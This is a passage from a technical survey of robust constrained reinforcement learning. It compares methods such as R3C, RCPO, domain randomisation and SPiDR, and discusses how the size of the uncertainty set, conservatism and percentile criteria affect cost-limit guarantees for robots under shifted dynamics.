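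The method is also limited in practice because the agent acts only in the nominal simulator. It observes where an altered robot would be after one step but never follows that robot further. If a heavier pole would gradually move the cart into states the agent has not visited, the critics have to extrapolate their value estimates there.

### What the first measurements showed

Mankowitz and colleagues added the method to two standard learning algorithms for continuous control, D4PG and DMPO. They tested the policies on six tasks, each with nine altered environments (ten for the four-legged robot) that the agent had not seen in training, and averaged the results over five training runs. They define overshoot as the amount by which the average cost per step exceeds its limit, or zero if it is within the limit. The highest possible return is 1,000.

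| Worst case applied to | D4PG return | D4PG overshoot | DMPO return | DMPO overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Reward only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Cost only | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Reward and cost (R3C) | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |
| Cost, with reward averaged over the copies | 723 | 0.12 | not tested | not tested |

R3C cut the overshoot by almost half and also raised the return. Making only the reward robust hardly reduced the cost, which supports the earlier warning that a "robust" constrained method may not protect its cost limit.

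An overshoot of 0.10 is still large. Mankowitz and colleagues list thresholds of 0.115 for the cart and pole and 0.1 for the walker, so a policy with this overshoot has about twice the permitted cost. R3C reduced violations but did not eliminate them. The average also doesn't show how the violations were distributed. Policies may have exceeded the limit badly in a few environments and met it in the others, or exceeded it moderately in nearly all of them.

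The remaining overshoot may occur because some test environments lie outside the training set, the critics underestimate the worst case, or the multiplier has not settled. The multiplier did behave as expected in one walker task with altered thigh lengths. For the non-robust agents, it soon fell to zero because they met the limit in the nominal simulator and had no information about the other environments. For R3C, it stayed positive and fluctuated. The R3C policy also met the limit in the altered walker, by such a wide margin that Mankowitz and colleagues suspected it was too cautious.

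### Soft worst cases

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, object that the true worst distribution may lie between the models on a finite list. This objection applies to R3C, which uses three copies of a simulator. R3C covers some of the gaps because it chooses a copy at every step and so mixes copies across states, but it doesn't cover a pole of intermediate length that happens to resonate with the controller.

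They also examine a shortcut, which is to draw m next states from one noisy simulator and keep only the worst. Putting all the probability on one of m equally likely outcomes requires a KL divergence of ln m. For ten samples that is 2.30, or 46 times the radius of 0.05 in the earlier machine example. The implied radius grows with m, so drawing more samples makes the estimate more pessimistic instead of more accurate.

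Kim and Sreenath's own method keeps every sample and gives the bad ones more weight, using the exponential weights of the KL worst case. The temperature that controls the weighting depends on the state and action. Solving for it exactly at each step would be slow, so a small network predicts it. Kim and Sreenath prove that value updates with an imperfect temperature still converge, and that an error of size δ in the temperature changes the updated value by at most a constant times δ². The method deals only with reward. Applying it to a cost limit would require a second temperature for the cost, and the theorem does not address how the two would interact.

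Queeney and Benosman's RAMU (2023) applies robustness to both reward and cost. It generates synthetic next states around the observed one and weights them with a risk measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. For the usual coherent risk measures, the weighted average equals a worst case over a set of reweighted distributions, so RAMU solves a kind of robust problem without an explicit adversary. Its original form needs data only from the nominal simulator.

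RAMU is one of 17 robust methods that Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, collected for a common benchmark. Their version draws five synthetic next states per step and weights them with the Wang transform. At their setting, the worst of the five counts for 46 per cent of the target and the best for 6 per cent, whereas equal weighting would give each 20 per cent. *SPiDR* notes that RAMU performs well in experiments but lacks a formal safety guarantee.

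### A trust region with two worst cases

Sun and colleagues wanted a guarantee that holds during training and not only at the end. Their robust constrained policy optimisation (RCPO) changes the policy a little at a time, within a "trust region" of KL radius δ around the current policy, because estimates made under the current policy are reliable only for similar ones. Each update has two parts:

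1. RCPO searches for the kernel that is worst for the current policy's reward, simulates the policy under that kernel, and finds the policy in the trust region with the highest estimated reward.
2. It searches for the kernel that is worst for the cost, then moves the new policy to the nearest one whose estimated worst-case cost is within the limit.

RCPO builds on *Constrained Policy Optimization*, which handles reward and cost in a single step. If the current policy is far enough over its cost limit, there may be no policy in the trust region that satisfies the constraint, and then the step has no solution. Splitting the update into separate reward and cost steps avoids this problem.

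The worst-case kernels also need adjustable parameters. For a large but finite state space, Sun and colleagues multiply each nominal probability by an exponential function of the next state's features, then rescale so the probabilities sum to one. The result resembles the worst-case kernel for a KL ball. For continuous states, they use a weighted sum of normal distributions whose means and spreads depend on the state and action. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters to make the policy perform as badly as possible within the uncertainty set.

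The worst kernel changes with the policy, so an exact bound on the improvement would need the worst kernel of the new policy, which hasn't been computed yet. RCPO uses the current policy's worst kernel instead and relies on the small step to limit the error.

Sun and colleagues prove that if the current policy is within its limit, the next one exceeds it by at most

ε + M/(1−γ) · ( 3√A/(1−γ)² + further terms ) · √(δ/2).

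Here ε is the error in finding the worst kernel, A is the number of actions, and M, which is at least 1, is the largest ratio between the state distributions that two kernels in the set produce. The bound shrinks with the trust region, as it should, but with γ = 0.99, two actions and a typical δ of 0.01, it is at least 300,000, although the total cost cannot exceed 100. Reducing the bound to 1 would require a δ of about 10⁻¹³, and the policy would then hardly change during training.

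The companion bound on reward is negative, so it limits how much the worst-case reward can fall in one update but does not guarantee a rise. Another theorem covers a policy that already exceeds its cost limit, and its bound grows with the current excess. Together, the theorems do not show in general that violations disappear over successive updates.

They also assume that the search finds a kernel within ε of the worst one. Sun and colleagues say that a large enough neural network can represent such a kernel, but gradient descent may still fail to find it, and RCPO would then underestimate the worst-case cost.

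The experiments are more encouraging than the bounds. In a gambling problem with a KL uncertainty set, RCPO met its limit throughout training and earned nearly as much reward as a robust method with no limit. Both that method and a non-robust constrained method broke the limit. On a frozen-lake grid, only RCPO met the limit, and it earned more reward than the non-robust constrained method. In a third problem, a chain of states, every method met the limit, so the results don't show whether RCPO is safer than the others.

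Only one test, Point Gather, used neural networks. In it, a simulated agent collects objects under a safety constraint. Sun and colleagues perturbed the environment with Gaussian noise and compared RCPO with two non-robust trust-region methods. RCPO earned much more reward and met its constraint. Random noise is a mild test, though, because it isn't chosen to exploit the policy's weaknesses and its effects partly cancel over a run, unlike those of a heavier limb or a worn motor, which change the dynamics in the same way at every step.

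### Domain randomisation and what averaging misses

Robot engineers rarely use any of these methods. Their standard tool is domain randomisation: they draw the simulator's physical parameters at random, perhaps afresh for each training run, so that the policy has to cope with a range of robots. It needs no adversary and suits simulators that run thousands of copies in parallel. With a cost limit, the problem becomes

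maximise the average of R(π,P_ξ) subject to the average of C(π,P_ξ) ≤ d,

where ξ stands for the random parameters. The limit applies to the average robot. Suppose that a policy has an expected cost of 8 in nine of ten simulators and 25 in the tenth. The average is 9.7, so the policy meets a limit of 10, yet one robot in ten has two and a half times the permitted cost.

Kim and Sreenath reweight the simulators towards those where the policy does badly, subject to a KL budget on the weights. Raising the budget moves the objective gradually from the average to the worst case. They apply this to reward, but the same calculation works for cost. With a budget of zero, the weights stay equal and the method is plain domain randomisation. With a budget of 0.1, the weight of the tenth simulator can rise from 0.10 to 0.26, and the weighted cost is then 12.4, above the limit. With a budget of ln 10,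 or about 2.3, all the weight can go to the tenth simulator, and the weighted cost is then the worst case of 25.

Averaging is only half of the problem, because the real robot may differ from every simulator. *SPiDR* proves that a policy trained with domain randomisation can then be unsafe even if all the simulators are close to reality. In its example, the agent makes one choice and then ends up either in a state that brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 per step for ever, or in one that brings neither. Take γ = 0.99 and a limit of 54.45:

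| Action | Chance of the costly state, every simulator | Expected cost, every simulator | Chance, real system | Expected cost, real system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 54.45 | 0.60 | 59.4 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 49.5 | 0.55 | 54.45 |

Action 1 earns more reward and meets the limit in simulation, so training selects it, but it breaks the limit in the real system. Every simulator in this example has the same error, so training against the worst one would also select action 1. Only an uncertainty set that extends beyond the simulators would prevent the violation.

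Drawing parameters from a wider range does not add physics that the training simulator leaves out, so the resulting policy can still be unsafe. *SPiDR* tested this approach in a simulated race-car task, where the test simulator included tyre forces and motor behaviour that the training simulator omitted. Randomising throttle values from 0.4 to 0.6 produced an unsafe policy, and so did every wider range tested, up to 0.1 to 0.9.

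### Adding disagreement to the cost

SPiDR (sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomisation) keeps the randomised simulators and adds a penalty to the cost wherever their predictions are doubtful. The idea comes from a bound on the real cost:

C(π,P*) ≤ average of C(π,P_ξ) + γL/(1−γ) × average Wasserstein distance.

The distance is between each simulator's next-state distribution and the real one, averaged over the states and actions the policy visits in simulation. L measures how sharply the real future cost changes between neighbouring states. As in the earlier formula for p-norm balls, a policy that avoids badly modelled states needs only a small correction.

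The safety theorem turns the correction into an extra cost at each step. A policy that keeps the enlarged cost within d in simulation also keeps the true cost within d on the real system. The theorem is correct, but the extra cost is larger than necessary, which errs on the side of safety. Adding γL times the distance at each step would be enough, but the paper adds γL/(1−γ) times the distance, which is 100 times as much at γ = 0.99.

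This penalty can't be computed because it depends on the real dynamics, so SPiDR uses a substitute. At each step, n simulators with different parameters predict the next state from the same state and action. SPiDR sums the variances of their predictions over all components of the state, multiplies the sum by a weight λ, and adds the result to the cost. Any solver for ordinary CMDPs can then train the policy, so the method avoids the minimax problem.

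A second theorem links the substitute to the true distance. It requires the real dynamics to lie within a small KL divergence of the simulators' average, so the real system can't produce any event that the simulators never produce. It also requires a bounded state space and a minimum spread among the predictions. Under these conditions, some λ is large enough to make the penalty safe. The theorem doesn't give a value for λ, because the constants depend on how far the simulators are from reality.

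A more serious limitation is that variance measures only how much the simulators disagree, and they can agree and still be wrong. In the three-state example, the sampled next states differ only by chance, and their variance is 0.2475 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 2. The penalty is therefore almost the same for both actions and acts like a uniform safety margin. It works better when the simulators disagree most where they are least accurate, which seems plausible near an unstable position. In a task where a cart swings up a pole, the variance was highest when the pole was nearly upright, where a small error determines which way it falls.

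### Results on two real robots

The *SPiDR* experiments with physical robots compare domain randomisation with a more pessimistic method. The comparison is clean because both methods had the same cost limit in training, and SPiDR with λ = 0 is plain domain randomisation. A fast remote-controlled car had to reach a goal past obstacles. A Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, incurred a cost of 1 at any time step where a joint entered the outer quarter of its range, since legs that move too far can collide. Each policy was trained entirely in simulation and then had five trials on the car or ten on the Go1.

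On both robots, domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality, while SPiDR met it in both. On the car, SPiDR also performed the task better, because policies from domain randomisation drove too fast and often overshot the goal. On the Go1, the two methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved to the real robot. Repeating the Go1 test with a different learning algorithm gave the same safety result.

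The researchers also used the car to test the uniform safety margin, training without the penalty but with a lower cost limit, first 7.5 and then 0. Costs on the real car fell, but not enough to meet the original limit. The training algorithm never found a policy that satisfied a limit of 0, even in simulation. These results are consistent with the earlier argument that one margin for all states is a poor substitute for knowing where the model is inaccurate.

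The recommended procedure begins with a large λ, tests the policy on the real robot, and lowers λ until the measured cost is close to the limit. Only the first deployment is "zero-shot", meaning it must be safe without any data from the real system, because later values of λ rely on real measurements. The safety of that first deployment depends on a good initial guess for λ. For the car, the researchers tested four positive values between 45 and 65, and λ = 45 was enough to meet the limit while still reaching the goal.

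With its default settings, RAMU followed commands in only 12 per cent of trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. However, RAMU had trained only on the nominal simulator, and *SPiDR* suggests that this is the main reason it failed and that adding domain randomisation could help. The result shows how much a walking robot needs varied training, but it is weak evidence about whether risk-weighted costs work.

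In most of the six simulated tasks, the test environment changed a physical parameter that training had held fixed. SPiDR met the cost limit in all six, while nominal training and domain randomisation each exceeded it in at least one. SPiDR and RAMU performed about equally well on the standard control tasks, but only SPiDR met the limit in the race-car task with the missing tyre physics.

On average, the penalty was large enough to cover the measured gap between training and test cost in every task, although only just for a simulated humanoid. Eight simulators per prediction were enough for safety in the three tasks where the researchers varied the number, and using up to 32 added little to the training time.

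### Benchmarks that test safety and shift together

Chen and colleagues ran many methods through the same tests, with 273 perturbation settings in all, whereas papers that introduce a method usually choose their own tasks, disturbances and competing methods. Most of the tests measure only reward. They include a comparison between domain randomisation and training against an adversary.

Across 220 settings of standard control tasks, robust methods outscored ordinary ones by 10.3 points under the mildest shifts and by 5.1 under the most severe. A score of 100 roughly matches a good reference policy. Both groups did worse as the shifts grew. In separate tests on a hopping robot, a version of domain randomisation scored highest when Chen and colleagues changed the robot's dynamics or delayed its actions. It beat a method in which an adversary pushes the robot during training, although one of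 the tests was a sudden push.

This comparison is not conclusive, because domain randomisation ran on the learning algorithm SAC while the adversarial method ran on PPO or TRPO. Chen and colleagues caution that robustness gains partly reflect the strength of the underlying algorithm. Random variation may well be the better way to protect average reward, but these tests do not measure cost, so they don't show which method is better at keeping a cost limit that has to hold for every kernel.

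The benchmark tests safety on two more demanding robots, using PPO as the learning algorithm throughout. In one task, a robot arm must pull a drawer open more than 30 centimetres while keeping its joints away from their limits, with a cost budget of 20 per episode. The 14 test conditions lie outside the ranges used in training. For example, training with random parameters used cabinets between 0.8 and 1.2 times the normal mass, and the tests used 0.6 and 1.4. Each condition covers 128 episodes for each of three training runs.

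The policies trained with domain randomisation and SPiDR had the same task success rate, each opening the drawer in 99.6 per cent of episodes. But the SPiDR policy stayed within the cost budget in 84 per cent of episodes, and the domain randomisation policy never did.

The contrast is weaker evidence about the effect of pessimism than it seems. The settings that Chen and colleagues list for domain randomisation include no cost budget, so that policy was not trained to protect its joints. SPiDR had the budget, a multiplier and the disagreement penalty, and the test cannot separate their effects. The 84 per cent figure also needs careful interpretation because it counts single episodes, and a policy whose average cost is well below 20 can still exceed 20 in one episode out of six.

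The other robot is a Unitree G1 humanoid, for which "safety" means staying upright for 20 seconds when its actions arrive 20 to 80 milliseconds late. With the two policies that had the highest task scores, it stayed upright in only about a quarter of these runs. Survival under delay is a useful measure but not a cost limit, so the drawer is the benchmark's only test of a constraint under shifted dynamics. Repeating the drawer test with domain randomisation trained under the same budget of 20 would show how much of SPiDR's advantage comes from the disagreement penalty.

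## Conservatism and the size of the uncertainty set

Robust training lowers the risk of breaking a cost limit, but it usually lowers reward too. Conservatism is the reward a policy loses under the true model because it also guards against other models. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since nobody knows in advance which model is true. The rest is avoidable, and each of its possible causes has a different remedy. The radius may be larger than the real error, the set may allow worst-case transitions in every state at once, one policy may have to serve transition kernels that call for different behaviour, or the statistical bounds may be loose.

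### The price of a larger radius

In the two-state hazard example, with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 10, a policy can have a hazard of at most 0.00112. A total-variation ball of radius ρ adds ρ to every hazard. The robust constraint therefore rules out a route with a nominal hazard of 0.001 once ρ exceeds 0.00012, and a route with a nominal hazard of 0.0002 once ρ exceeds 0.00092. When ρ exceeds 0.00112, even a policy that never fails under the nominal model is infeasible, so no feasible policy exists.

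The choice between going fast and going slow shows how the reward falls as the uncertainty set grows. Going fast earns a reward of 1 per step at a nominal hazard of 0.002, and going slow has neither reward nor nominal hazard.

| Radius | Chance of going fast | Nominal reward | Nominal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.561 | 50.5 | 10.0 |
| 0.00025 | 0.436 | 40.1 | 7.9 |
| 0.0005 | 0.311 | 29.3 | 5.8 |
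| 0.00075 | 0.186 | 18.0 | 3.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.061 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| above 0.00112 | no feasible policy | – | – |

Each increase of 0.0001 in the radius of the uncertainty set lowers the reward by about 4.5 units. If the nominal model is right, a user who chose a radius of 0.0005 has given up 42 per cent of the reward for no benefit. If both hazards are 0.0005 higher than in the nominal model, that user's policy has a cost of exactly 10, compared with 13.8 for the policy trained without an uncertainty set.

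According to *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026), the robust problem becomes a "worst-path" problem once the radius of the KL ball reaches ln(1/p), where p is the smallest transition probability in the nominal model. At that radius, the ball contains the distribution that puts all its probability on the least likely next state. In the earlier machine example, where failure had a nominal probability of 0.1, this happens at a radius of 2.3. The adversary can then make the machine fail with certainty, and the nominal probabilities no longer matter except to determine which transitions are possible.

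### When no policy is feasible

Users can easily mistake an infeasible problem for a failure of the algorithm, because a Lagrangian method doesn't report infeasibility. The worst-case cost stays above the limit, so the multiplier keeps rising and training drifts towards whichever policy has the lowest worst-case cost. The resulting policy does almost nothing and still breaks its limit.

Dynamic programming can check feasibility for one limit and an sa-rectangular set by finding the lowest achievable worst-case cost, although the problem is NP-hard with many limits. In the hazard example with ρ = 0.002, the lowest worst-case cost is 16.5, so more training won't help meet a limit below that. The user has to raise the limit to 16.5 or shrink the set.

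One can also start with a finished policy and raise the radius until the worst-case cost reaches the limit. The safer route stays within the limit for errors up to 0.00092, and the other route for errors up to 0.00012. An engineer may find it easier to judge whether an error of that size is plausible than to choose the right radius before training.

### Cutting the budget instead

A simpler way to be cautious is to train on the nominal model with a lower cost limit. In the hazard example, a robust constraint with a radius of 0.0005 allows a nominal hazard of up to 0.00062, which has a nominal cost of 5.8. It therefore accepts exactly the same policies as an ordinary constraint with a limit of 5.8. The ordinary constraint is much easier to handle because it keeps the linear program and strong duality.

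The two coincide here because every policy's hazard rises by the same amount, but they differ when some policies are more sensitive to error than others. Suppose an agent can take an old road or a new route. On the old road, wear costs 0.07 at every step and engineers know the dynamics exactly, so the cost is 7.0 under every kernel in the set. The new route has an estimated hazard of 0.0005 and a nominal cost of 4.7, but it has so few records that the radius there has to be 0.001. Its hazard could therefore be as high as 0.0015, for a cost of 12.9.

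A robust constraint with a limit of 10 accepts the road and rejects the new route. Cutting the nominal budget to 5.8 does the opposite. No nominal budget gets both right, since it would have to be at least 7.0 to accept the road and below 4.7 to reject the new route. Budget cuts are therefore reasonable when the model is about equally uncertain everywhere the agent might go. Otherwise, they can push the agent towards places where the nominal cost is low because nobody has studied them closely.

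### Setting the radius from data

When the nominal model comes from recorded transitions, statistics can supply the radius. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, set out the standard construction. For S states, A actions and n recorded transitions from a given state and action, the set contains every distribution p with

‖p − p̂‖₁ ≤ √( (2/n) ln( S·A·2^S / δ ) ),

where p̂ is the vector of observed frequencies. The bound fails at any one state and action with probability at most δ/(SA). Adding up these chances over all the pairs (a union bound) shows that the whole set contains the true kernel, and so protects the limit, with probability at least 1−δ. At δ = 0.05, up to one data set in twenty may produce a set that misses the true kernel, and the guarantee then says nothing.

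The data requirement is severe. Take one state and action with two possible outcomes, and ask for a total-variation radius of 0.001 at 95 per cent confidence. In 1-norm terms the radius is 0.002. A slightly sharper version of the bound has 2^S − 2 where Petrik and Russell have 2^S, and it gives

n = (2 / 0.002²) ln(2/0.05) ≈ 1.8 million.

With 2^S, the number is 2.2 million. Certifying the route with a hazard of 0.001 requires a radius below 0.00012, which takes about 120 million samples.

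Larger models need even more samples. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the formula requires about 350 million samples for each of the 10,000 state-action pairs. Nearly all of the logarithm, which is 705, comes from 2^S, which covers every possible subset of next states. The union bound over pairs adds only about 9. Petrik and Russell show that ln(S²A/δ) is enough if the states can be ranked by value in advance, which reduces the requirement to 9.6 million samples per pair. They derived this mainly to show how much of the pessimism comes from the bound.

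The bound is loose even in the two-outcome case because it has to hold for any probability, including one half, where the standard error of an estimated frequency is about 16 times larger than at 0.001. Suppose an engineer records 3,000 steps without a failure. The standard bound allows a hazard of up to 0.025 and hence a worst-case cost of 71. But a hazard of 0.001 or more would produce such a record at most 5 per cent of the time, so a direct calculation from the same data puts the hazard below 0.001 and the cost below 9.0, with 95 per cent confidence. Only the direct calculation shows that the route meets the cost limit. Before collecting more data, it is worth checking whether a bound suited to rare events is tight enough.

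Russel and colleagues used the standard formula in their inventory test, with 100 samples for each state and action. For a problem with 10 states and 10 actions, that gives a total-variation radius of about 0.24, hundreds of times the largest tolerable radius in the hazard example. They also set δ to 0.9, which guarantees only 10 per cent coverage. They may have meant 0.1, which would increase the radius only to 0.26, because the radius depends much more on the number of samples than on δ.

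### Ranges chosen by hand

Most robot experiments don't use such a formula. Mankowitz and colleagues say it is common to choose both the training set and the unseen test environments by hand, and that practitioners often know their systems well enough to do so.

A hand-picked range has no coverage probability, meaning no estimate of how likely the real system is to fall inside it. If the same person also chooses the tests, a policy can pass them and still fail in ways that person did not consider. A statistical radius accounts only for sampling error in data from one system at one time. If an engineer knows that a robot will carry a heavier load next month, no amount of data from this month will add that load to the set. The engineer can combine the two methods by listing several physical conditions and using data to set the radius around each one. These data have to come from the real system,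 since more simulator output only describes the simulator.

### All states at their worst together

A rectangular set can be far too pessimistic even when the radius for each state is right. Suppose a machine performs one of 100 tasks at each step, drawn at random. Engineers have estimated each task's hazard separately at 0.001, with independent and roughly normal errors and a standard error of 0.0002. For the set to contain all 100 true hazards with 95 per cent probability, each upper limit must be about 3.3 standard errors above the estimate, at 0.00166. The adversary then raises every hazard to its upper limit at once, and the worst-case cost is 14.1.

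But the cost depends only on the average of the 100 hazards. Errors in the individual estimates partly cancel, so the average has a standard error of 0.00002 and is below 0.00103 with 95 per cent probability. At 0.00103 the cost is 9.3, which is within the limit. Under the rectangular set, a machine that is very probably safe appears to exceed its limit by 41 per cent, and this effect grows with the number of separately estimated states.

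Linking the states is the obvious remedy, and the r-rectangular sets of Goyal and Grand-Clement do so while staying tractable. They also measured how much reward is lost by using r-rectangular and s-rectangular sets. They used two problems without cost limits, a 10-state problem about when to repair a deteriorating machine and a 6-state problem about drug doses for a patient. They scaled rewards so that the best nominal policy earns 100, and τ is the largest change allowed in any single probability. The table compares each robust policy with the best nominal policy over the same set.

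| Problem and set | τ | Nominal reward lost | Worst-case reward gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, s-rectangular | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Machine, s-rectangular | 0.09 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Machine, r-rectangular | 0.05 to 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Patient, s-rectangular | 0.05 | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| Patient, s-rectangular | 0.09 | 10.4 | 7.2 |
| Patient, r-rectangular | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Patient, r-rectangular | 0.09 | 7.1 | 0.9 |

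In every row where robust optimisation changed the policy, the new policy lost more under the nominal model than it gained in the worst case. The trade-off is clearly poor in the last row. For the machine, the r-rectangular policy was identical to the nominal one.

Goyal and Grand-Clement conclude that r-rectangular sets are less conservative. The measurements support that for the sets they built, but the links between states are probably not the reason. Grand-Clément and colleagues' equivalence result shows that the links don't change the worst case in problems like these, which they think undermines the case for models that include them. The difference in the sets' sizes is a likelier explanation. The s-rectangular set gives all actions in a state one shared allowance, which the adversary can use on whichever action the policy takes. By the definitions of the two sets, a single next-state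 distribution can therefore move about 1.4 times as far as in the r-rectangular set in the machine example, and about 1.7 times as far in the patient example. A fair test would first make these distances equal.

The experiments also compared the policies on kernels drawn at random rather than chosen adversarially. Over 10,000 such kernels with τ = 0.09, the s-rectangular policy for the machine earned 95.8 on average, and the nominal policy earned 97.6. The robust policy does better than the nominal one near its worst case, but slightly worse on almost all other kernels.

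When an s-rectangular set describes the real uncertainty, it can still give up less reward than an sa-rectangular set. In the earlier example, making the two actions share one radius doubled the permitted chance of going fast. This gain is justified only if a larger error in one action really does mean a smaller possible error in the other.

### One policy for incompatible conditions

Some conservatism would remain even with a perfect uncertainty set. Suppose the agent in the communication network may refuse traffic and has a cost limit of 7, and traffic is heavy with a probability h between 0.05 and 0.10. To stay within the limit at h = 0.10, the agent can accept only 71 per cent of the traffic. If h is actually 0.05, this policy earns a reward of 3.5 and uses only half of the budget, whereas accepting all the traffic would have earned 4.95 and still met the limit. The worst cases for reward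 and cost lie at opposite ends of the range, and one fixed policy has to allow for both.

A smaller set helps only if the designer can justify excluding one of the ends. A policy that estimates h during operation could do better, but it needs memory and may exceed the limit while learning.

Making only the cost robust keeps the full guarantee on cost. It also gives the highest nominal reward of any robustly feasible policy, because it maximises nominal reward over those policies. It earned a lower return than R3C in the tests described earlier, but those tests measured reward in altered environments.

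### Sets shaped to the decision

A set that contains the true kernel gives a valid bound for every policy at once. Petrik and Russell object that this is more than anyone needs, because the user deploys one policy. Stated for costs, their condition is that, in every state and for the action the policy takes there,

max_{p∈U(s,a)} Σ p(s′) W(s′) ≥ Σ p*(s′) W(s′),

where p* is the true next-state distribution and W is the policy's own table of worst-case costs. The set has to reach far enough in one direction, towards higher W, and its extent in other directions is irrelevant. It need not even contain p*.

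Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, show how reshaping the uncertainty set can reduce conservatism, using an example with three possible outcomes. Two have a reward of 0.25 and the third has a reward of −1. The data leave much more doubt about how probability is split between the first two than about the probability of the third. An ordinary 1-norm ball has to be wide enough to cover the doubt about the split, which doesn't affect the expected return, and the adversary can use that width to make the bad outcome more likely. Behzadian and colleagues reweight the norm so that the ball is narrow in the direction that changes the bad outcome's probability. They report that the return guaranteed with 80 per cent confidence rises from −0.06 to 0.16. The direction of the effect is right, but the figures can't be exact, because the probability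 of the bad outcome has an 80 per cent upper limit of 0.077, which caps any such guarantee at 0.153.

They also show that the robust policy loses at most 1/(1−γ) times the largest "span" of the set compared with the best possible guarantee, where span is the largest difference in expected value between two distributions in the set. The bound doesn't depend on the set's volume, so choosing the set with the smallest volume that has the required coverage is the wrong goal.

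Both papers favor Bayesian sets. Combining a prior over kernels with the recorded data gives a posterior distribution, from which one draws many kernels. An ordinary ball is centered on the mean of these draws, with a radius chosen to contain the required share of them. Petrik and Russell's RSVF instead starts from a guess at the value table, builds a set large enough to protect that table, and solves the robust problem to get a new table. If the set doesn't protect the new table, RSVF adds that table to the list the set must protect and repeats.

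An RCMDP needs more than one such set, because a set shaped to the reward may be narrow where the cost is sensitive. The designer can build one set for the reward and one for each cost, and divide δ among them. The robust problem already takes these worst cases separately, so its formulation allows separate sets.

The prior is the weak point, especially for rare failures. After 3,000 steps without a failure, a uniform prior on the hazard gives a 95 per cent upper limit of 0.00100, about the same as the direct calculation. A prior worth 10,000 earlier failure-free steps lowers the limit to 0.00023. This is a good use of evidence if those steps came from a similar machine in similar conditions. But if the prior reflects only optimism, the certificate gives little assurance, and the mistake can't be detected from the 3,000 real steps.

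### Averages and percentiles

Soft robustness replaces the worst case with an average over the uncertainty set. Mankowitz and colleagues averaged only the reward and got a return close to R3C's, but the soft version tended to do worse under large disturbances. They suggest the soft version for users who expect moderate shifts and want a less cautious policy.

Averaging the cost has the same weakness as domain randomisation, since some deployments can break a limit that holds on average. It can even be slightly looser than ignoring the uncertainty. If a route's hazard is 0.0005, 0.001 or 0.0015 with equal probability, the average cost is 8.9, compared with 9.0 at the middle hazard, because each equal increase in hazard adds less cost than the last.

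A percentile criterion lies between the average and the worst case. Applied to a limit, it requires

Pr( C(π,P) ≤ d ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where P follows the posterior distribution. With δ = 0.05, the policy has to keep its limit for 95 per cent of the plausible kernels. Finance has the same idea under the name "value at risk", as *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. The criterion avoids the waste in the example with 100 tasks, because it looks at the distribution of the total cost instead of pushing each hazard to its own limit.

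A fixed policy is easy to check by drawing 1,000 kernels, computing the ordinary cost under each, and counting how many of those costs exceed d. Finding the best policy is harder. Delage and Mannor, who introduced the criterion for Markov decision processes in 2010, showed that optimising it is NP-hard, as the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) recounts. Behzadian and colleagues therefore treat the robust problem as a safe approximation. If U holds at least 95 per cent of the posterior probability, every robustly feasible policy also meets the 95 per cent criterion. However, a policy can meet the criterion without being robustly feasible, and the policies excluded in this way show how conservative the approximation is. One can look for them by training with a smaller radius than coverage requires and then testing the resulting policy on posterior draws.

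The percentile criterion does not bound a policy's cost in the remaining 5 per cent, where it may be 10.1 or 90. The criterion also depends on the prior, and it is poorly suited to adversarial settings, since an adversary doesn't draw kernels from a posterior.

### Shrinking the set as data arrive

The statistical radius falls like 1/√n, so four times the data halves it. Bayesian sets shrink at the same rate, because the posterior becomes approximately normal with a covariance proportional to 1/n. A system can therefore start with a wide set and a cautious policy, and retrain as records accumulate. In the table for going fast and slow, halving the radius from 0.001 raises the reward from 6.0 to 29.3, and halving it again raises the reward to 40.1.

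Repeated updates weaken the overall confidence guarantee. If an engineer rebuilds the set 20 times, each at 95 per cent confidence, the permitted chances of error add up to 100 per cent, and the union bound guarantees nothing about all 20 sets together. Dividing the 5 per cent among the updates fixes this and enlarges the radius only slightly, because the radius depends on δ through a logarithm. Drift is harder to handle. If a machine has worn down since the old records were collected, including them makes the radius smaller but the set wrong. The designer therefore has to discard old data or add an allowance for wear that does not shrink as data accumulate.

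The uncertainty set also shrinks only where the agent goes. If a wide radius rules out the new route, the agent never takes it, so it collects no data there and the radius stays wide. This can last indefinitely, even when the route is safe. To end it, the agent has to try the avoided route deliberately, under supervision or with a separate budget for the harm the trials might cause.

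## What a worst-case cost guarantee leaves uncovered

A robustly feasible policy π satisfies

E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ) ] ≤ d for every kernel P in U,

If U is sa-rectangular, the limit also holds when the kernel changes from step to step within U.

The inequality limits only the average discounted cost. It holds only for kernels in U, and it assumes that the policy sees the true state sₜ and that c assigns a cost to every harm that matters. Any of these conditions can fail in a real system even if the proof is correct. Engineers often add a run-time check as a backup, but a check that uses the nominal model to predict the next state repeats that model's errors.

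### Dynamics outside the set

If the real kernel P* lies outside U, the worst-case cost over U does not directly bound the real cost. This problem arises in *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape ($E^4$)* (2021), whose exploration algorithm must be able to return from unknown states to known ones within a cost budget. If the uncertainty set omits the true transitions, the algorithm can guarantee staying within the budget only in trivial cases, such as when every path reaches a known state in time. A set that is too broad may leave no policy that meets the budget.

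A near miss does limited damage. Suppose P* lies within total variation e of some kernel in U at every state and action. By the bound on cost change from the first section, the real cost is at most

d + 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ+γe).

With γ = 0.99 and d = 10, the bound is 11.0 for e = 0.0001, 19.0 for e = 0.001 and 59.7 for e = 0.01. It is therefore useful when the radius is slightly too small, but little help when the model omits a failure mechanism, because e is then unknown. A KL ball is especially vulnerable to this problem because it excludes every event with a nominal probability of zero.

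### Bad episodes behind a good average

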